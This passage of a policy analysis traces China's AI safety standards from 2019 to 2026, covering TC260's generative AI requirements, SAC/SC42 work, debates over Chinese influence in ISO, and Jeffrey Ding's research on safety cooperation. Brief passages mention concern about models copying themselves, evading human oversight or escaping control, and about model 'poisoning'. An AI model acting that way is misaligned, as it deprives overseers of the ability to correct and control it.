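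The Chinese proposals in Beijing, described in the same analysis, were a better guide to what followed. They covered neural networks, model compression and knowledge maps, which are all general techniques. The later standard on knowledge engineering and a current project on describing machine learning models are close to those subjects. The forecast was more accurate within China, where by 2025 SAC/SC42 was drafting guidance for grading the intelligence of televisions, glasses and earphones. Commercial experience seems to have influenced the standards Chinese companies wrote for their own market more than the proposals they took to SC 42.

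### The dispute over Chinese influence

Sheehan and Feldgoise are more sceptical about Chinese control. They argue that anyone who wants to force through a bad standard must get it past a committee that works by consensus and then persuade companies to adopt it voluntarily. They examined what 15 US-based organisations, mostly industry associations, had told the American government about Chinese participation. One described a case of undue influence, and two more said the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that others may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.

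They also found that China was gaining the posts people worry about more slowly than before. It held 69 ISO secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. The worst abuses they describe are mostly in the ITU, where governments are the members. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal.

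The freedom to ignore a standard gives less protection in some fields than in others. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that companies can't easily abandon an agreed 5G standard, since phones and networks have to connect. AI risk standards don't raise this compatibility problem, but companies can't ignore one that a regulator has written into law.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are much more alarmed. They report that China filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025 and tried to lead 285 international standards, a significant increase on the year before. These totals come from the Chinese government and cover far more than AI, and Wong and Fedasiuk concede that some of the activity may be meant to maximise volume. Ding's objections to counting proposals apply fully to these totals.

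Wong and Fedasiuk's main argument, however, is that Chinese rules will spread with Chinese technology, which doesn't depend on committees. A country that buys its data centres from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese AI rules for convenience. Chinese models would already comply with those rules, but American companies would have to build a separate version, stay out of the market, or censor their models. Wong and Fedasiuk put Chinese investment and contracts in digital infrastructure at more than $22 billion across 106 countries since 2017.

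Sheehan and Feldgoise had looked for this kind of lock-in three years earlier and found few documented cases beyond railways. Chinese experts told them that the many agreements to recognise each other's standards had "no substance". That finding predates the spread of cheap Chinese AI models, so it may no longer hold. But Wong and Fedasiuk, who most fear the spread of China's checks on training data, don't name a country that has adopted them. Their closest examples are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia. Their account of how influence could spread is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that it has spread this way.

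Both pairs want the United States to take a larger part in writing international rules, much as Ding did. Mattlin and colleagues suggest this has become more urgent because Washington's recent turn away from a rules-based order has opened new chances for China, whose chances in international committees had been restricted by rivalry with the United States. They also argue that China is directing more effort towards developing countries. ANSI has so far kept the SC 42 secretariat despite Washington's turn.

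## From the white paper to China's AI safety standards, 2019 to 2026

China's influence abroad is still disputed, but at home its standards bodies have built the kind of system the white paper proposed. They have also added controls on political content, which the excerpts don't mention.

### The growth of the domestic system

TC260, the cybersecurity committee, published a white paper on AI security standards in 2019. The government issued guidelines for AI standards in 2020, and the new edition of the CESI white paper came out in 2021. In July 2024 MIIT published further guidelines, which SAC/SC42 now follows in most of its work. According to CSET's translation, their targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting standards and putting them into practice, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

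The plans soon exceeded the targets. According to SESEC, officials had identified 280 standards for the national AI system by July 2025 and 344 by December. National standards accounted for most of the increase, rising from 83 to 136. In August 2026, MIIT said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That is far more than 50, although the total may include standards from before 2024.

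Safety is a larger part of this work than it was in 2018, when the white paper listed 200 standards, ten of them under *anquan*. In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at a single meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Representatives of more than 200 organisations attended.

China also reports leading many more international AI standards than its record in SC 42 would suggest. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the State Administration for Market Regulation, SAC's parent agency, counts 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total covers many committees and seems to include unfinished standards. Even so, it partly supports the 2018 forecast that China would contribute most on applications,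 since 63% of the standards are for particular sectors.

### The generative AI security requirements

In February 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services. They set out how companies must check their training data and their models' output, and name more than 30 risks. Some of these, including algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, were already concerns in 2018. Others relate to how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. TC260 also added a clause, not in its October 2023 draft, on assessing the security of the hardware and software that a model depends on.

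TC260's requirements then became the basis for a national standard. A draft came out in May 2024, and China completed the final version in April 2025, along with two companion standards, one on labeling data for generative AI and one on the data used to train and fine-tune models.

CSET (2025), summarizing its translations of these documents, concludes that they reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. This is a fair description of the draft national standard, but CSET's examples of objectionable output include pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many companies outside China also try to stop their models from producing most of these, so the political controls are the distinctive part.

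*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Ding co-wrote, compares Chinese and American policy documents and further supports CSET's reading. It found that TC260's requirements mentioned the use of AI to write malware and, in one 2024 version, to make chemical or biological weapons. A later draft dropped the mention of these weapons. The paper also examined an MIIT-linked think tank's safety benchmark, which tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography.

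That classification affects what a test can find. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. The test in the American documents was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if its answers helped someone build a weapon but contained no forbidden text.

### Attention to other risks

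CSET's conclusion fits the generative AI standards better than Chinese AI standards as a whole. In October 2025 China published GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary standard from SAC/SC42's working group on trustworthy AI that covers how well organisations manage AI risk. SESEC reports that the standard grades risks by level, sets requirements for managing them and includes a numerical method for rating an AI product. The white paper called for risk research and safety assessment, and this standard is much closer to that than a list of forbidden content is.

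In September 2025, TC260 released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a year after the first. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the change as a move from a fixed list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

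Some Chinese officials now also worry about losing control of AI, a danger the excerpts barely touched on in their warning about autonomous decisions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. In documents collected in April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues had found some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight in the Chinese documents, but much more in the American ones.

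### A Chinese-led international standard and its Chinese counterpart

The white paper called for China to promote universal principles and standards. ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification on addressing risks in generative AI, is a good test of how far Chinese standards bodies will follow such rules themselves. Chinese experts lead its development in SC 42, so nobody can say foreigners imposed it.

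In December 2025, SAC/SC42's working group on trustworthy AI discussed a proposal for a Chinese national standard on the same subject. The main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud. They had also contributed to the international document and based their draft on its framework. The working group wanted to keep the two timetables aligned.

Participants at the meeting then considered whether China would adopt the international standard. A country can adopt one as it stands or with limited changes. The expert from Alibaba Cloud said China would probably do neither, because the international specifications were unlikely to work directly there and the drafters expected to make too many changes for the result to count even as a modified adoption.

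Most of the Chinese experts liked the proposal anyway. Many wanted to publish it urgently, even before the international document was finished, to give China an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage. SESEC does not specify which parts needed changing. Rules on political content are an obvious possible reason, but differences in Chinese law or the local market could also explain the need for changes.

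China's risk management standard had already followed the same pattern. GB/T 46347-2025 takes its description of the risk management process from an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, but has its own model for assessing risk, and it too is not an adoption. In both cases the Chinese drafters used an outline shared with other countries but set the requirements themselves. Ding hoped in 2021 that taking part in international work would bring China's domestic standards closer to other countries' standards. These two documents have moved closer in structure, which should make them easier for a foreign company to understand, but the company would still have to check its product separately against the Chinese requirements.

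Officials describe the relationship between domestic and international standards more favorably. At a press conference in November 2026, Sun Wei of the market regulator said China keeps the two compatible, according to Legal Daily's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026). The regulator also said China had worked with several countries on a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Xinhua doesn't give the guideline's number, but it is almost certainly TS 25568. A shared framework may be enough for compatibility in Sun's sense, but it falls well short of the universal rules envisioned in the white paper.

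### Whether voluntary standards work like regulation

The claim by Ding and colleagues that voluntary Chinese standards can work like regulation has held up fairly well. China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors, reports that regulators often use voluntary GB/T standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

China's slow progress on an AI law has made standards more important. The government took a comprehensive law off its 2025 legislative agenda and chose to rely on pilots, standards and narrower rules. In November 2026 the country still had no national law devoted to AI, according to the business outlet Caixin (2026).

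Existing binding rules give companies a reason to follow the voluntary standards. Providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ignoring the tests in TC260's standard when preparing that assessment would be risky. SAC/SC42 also wrote three voluntary standards on large models, published in December 2025, to support the government's rules on generative AI and on synthetic media. CESI calls them China's first national framework for evaluating large models.

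The evidence is weakest on enforcement. CSET questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the generative AI standards while rushing to develop new models. Regulators may expect compliance without checking for it, and none of these accounts describes a company being punished for failing to meet a voluntary AI standard.

Companies used to pay little attention to GB/Z guidance documents, but these now carry some weight. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes them as "steppingstones" to formal standards and says they may support future conditions for selling in China. SAC featured two sets of them prominently at a press conference in 2026. One grades the intelligence of devices such as phones and televisions. The other covers how AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, identify and communicate with each other.

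Officials publish guidance while a technology is still changing, companies try it out, and the committee may then turn it into a voluntary or even a mandatory standard. The device series was awaiting final approval in December 2025 and had come out by June 2026, so the first stage can be quick. However, SESEC names no AI guidance that has completed the later stages. It also has some reason to urge companies to get involved early, since it exists to help European industry follow Chinese standards.

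Guidance on connecting AI agents may not be binding today, but a company that ignores it could have to redesign its product if the guidance becomes compulsory. This mechanism differs from the audits that Ding and colleagues described.

### The life-cycle standards announced in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that the government would speed up AI legislation and create safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden on companies, Wang promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test products under supervision.

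These are still intentions. The report gives no date for the law and no list of standards. TC260 had already been using the idea of life-cycle governance for more than a year. The duty to disclose incidents could matter more. The white paper called for companies to keep records and accept supervision, but the excerpts do not call for them to report failures.

Wang also called for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate their regulatory frameworks, according to Sina Finance (2026). As in 2018, the worry is that no country can manage the risks alone. But coordination requires less of governments than universal rules would, and it allows separate requirements like those planned for generative AI.

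### Ding's later research on cooperation and safety

Ding has since studied whether rivals can cooperate on safety. For the comparison he worked on with Siddiqui, the team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, and rated how far the two countries agreed on each.

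| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, pilots |

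The white paper had emphasized liability, transparency and privacy most. Of the three, the two countries came to agree only on transparency by this measure, and liability and privacy were among the subjects on which they agreed least.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on technical standards, through ISO or a new forum, limited to the safety of commercial products. Suitable subjects would be reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Siddiqui and colleagues would leave national security to talks between governments. Government talks now have a firmer basis, since ifeng reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

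The ratings are informed judgements that two of the researchers made separately, settling disagreements by discussion, without a statistical check on consistency. Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor has rescinded. Countries whose documents agree can also differ in practice. Both countries wanted model evaluations, for example, but Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content.

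Ding has also looked at older dangerous technologies, including nuclear power and civil aviation, in which China has a remarkable safety record. Schmidt Sciences' *Jeffrey Ding*, a profile from the philanthropy behind his fellowship, explains that many researchers nonetheless expect AI accidents to be especially severe in China, because autocratic governments tend to suppress information and face little public accountability.

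In *Reputation Collectives* (2026), Ding and Dennis Li argue that international industry associations help to explain this. In some industries, one company's accident damages the reputation of all the others, so the stronger companies gain by helping the weakest. Their associations protect members from public shaming and subsidise the weakest companies' efforts to raise safety standards. Other associations work more like exclusive clubs, setting strict standards and denying membership benefits to companies that fall short. Ding and Li show the difference by examining how international associations dealt with Chinese companies in nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals.

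For AI, this suggests that Chinese safety standards could improve without relying on governments or formal standards committees. That would work only if AI companies shared a reputation. A disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, but a chatbot's mistakes may only send customers to a competitor. An association that protects its members from public criticism may also withhold the information about accidents that Wang wants companies to disclose.

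An earlier article, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), examines how governments cooperate on nuclear safety. Ding found that governments could share simple safety technologies more easily than complex ones, which require scientists to work closely enough to pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets. The United States shared basic devices with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s. If AI safety depends on similar know-how, a published standard will transfer only part of it.

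### Delays in publishing Chinese standards

When CESI released the white paper in 2018, Chinese readers could study it immediately, and English readers needed only a translation. CSET reports that China's standards body now often waits months to publish the full text of new generative AI safety standards, so even Chinese readers may not have access to them. The main standard of April 2025 became public after two months. By 19 December 2025, eight months after China completed the two companion standards, CSET had still not found a full public copy of either.

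CSET therefore translated the April 2024 drafts of the two companion standards and published the translations in October and November 2025. Drafts are useful evidence of what officials were considering, but they can't establish what companies must now do, because requirements can change substantially in revision. TC260, for example, removed chemical and biological weapons from its requirements.
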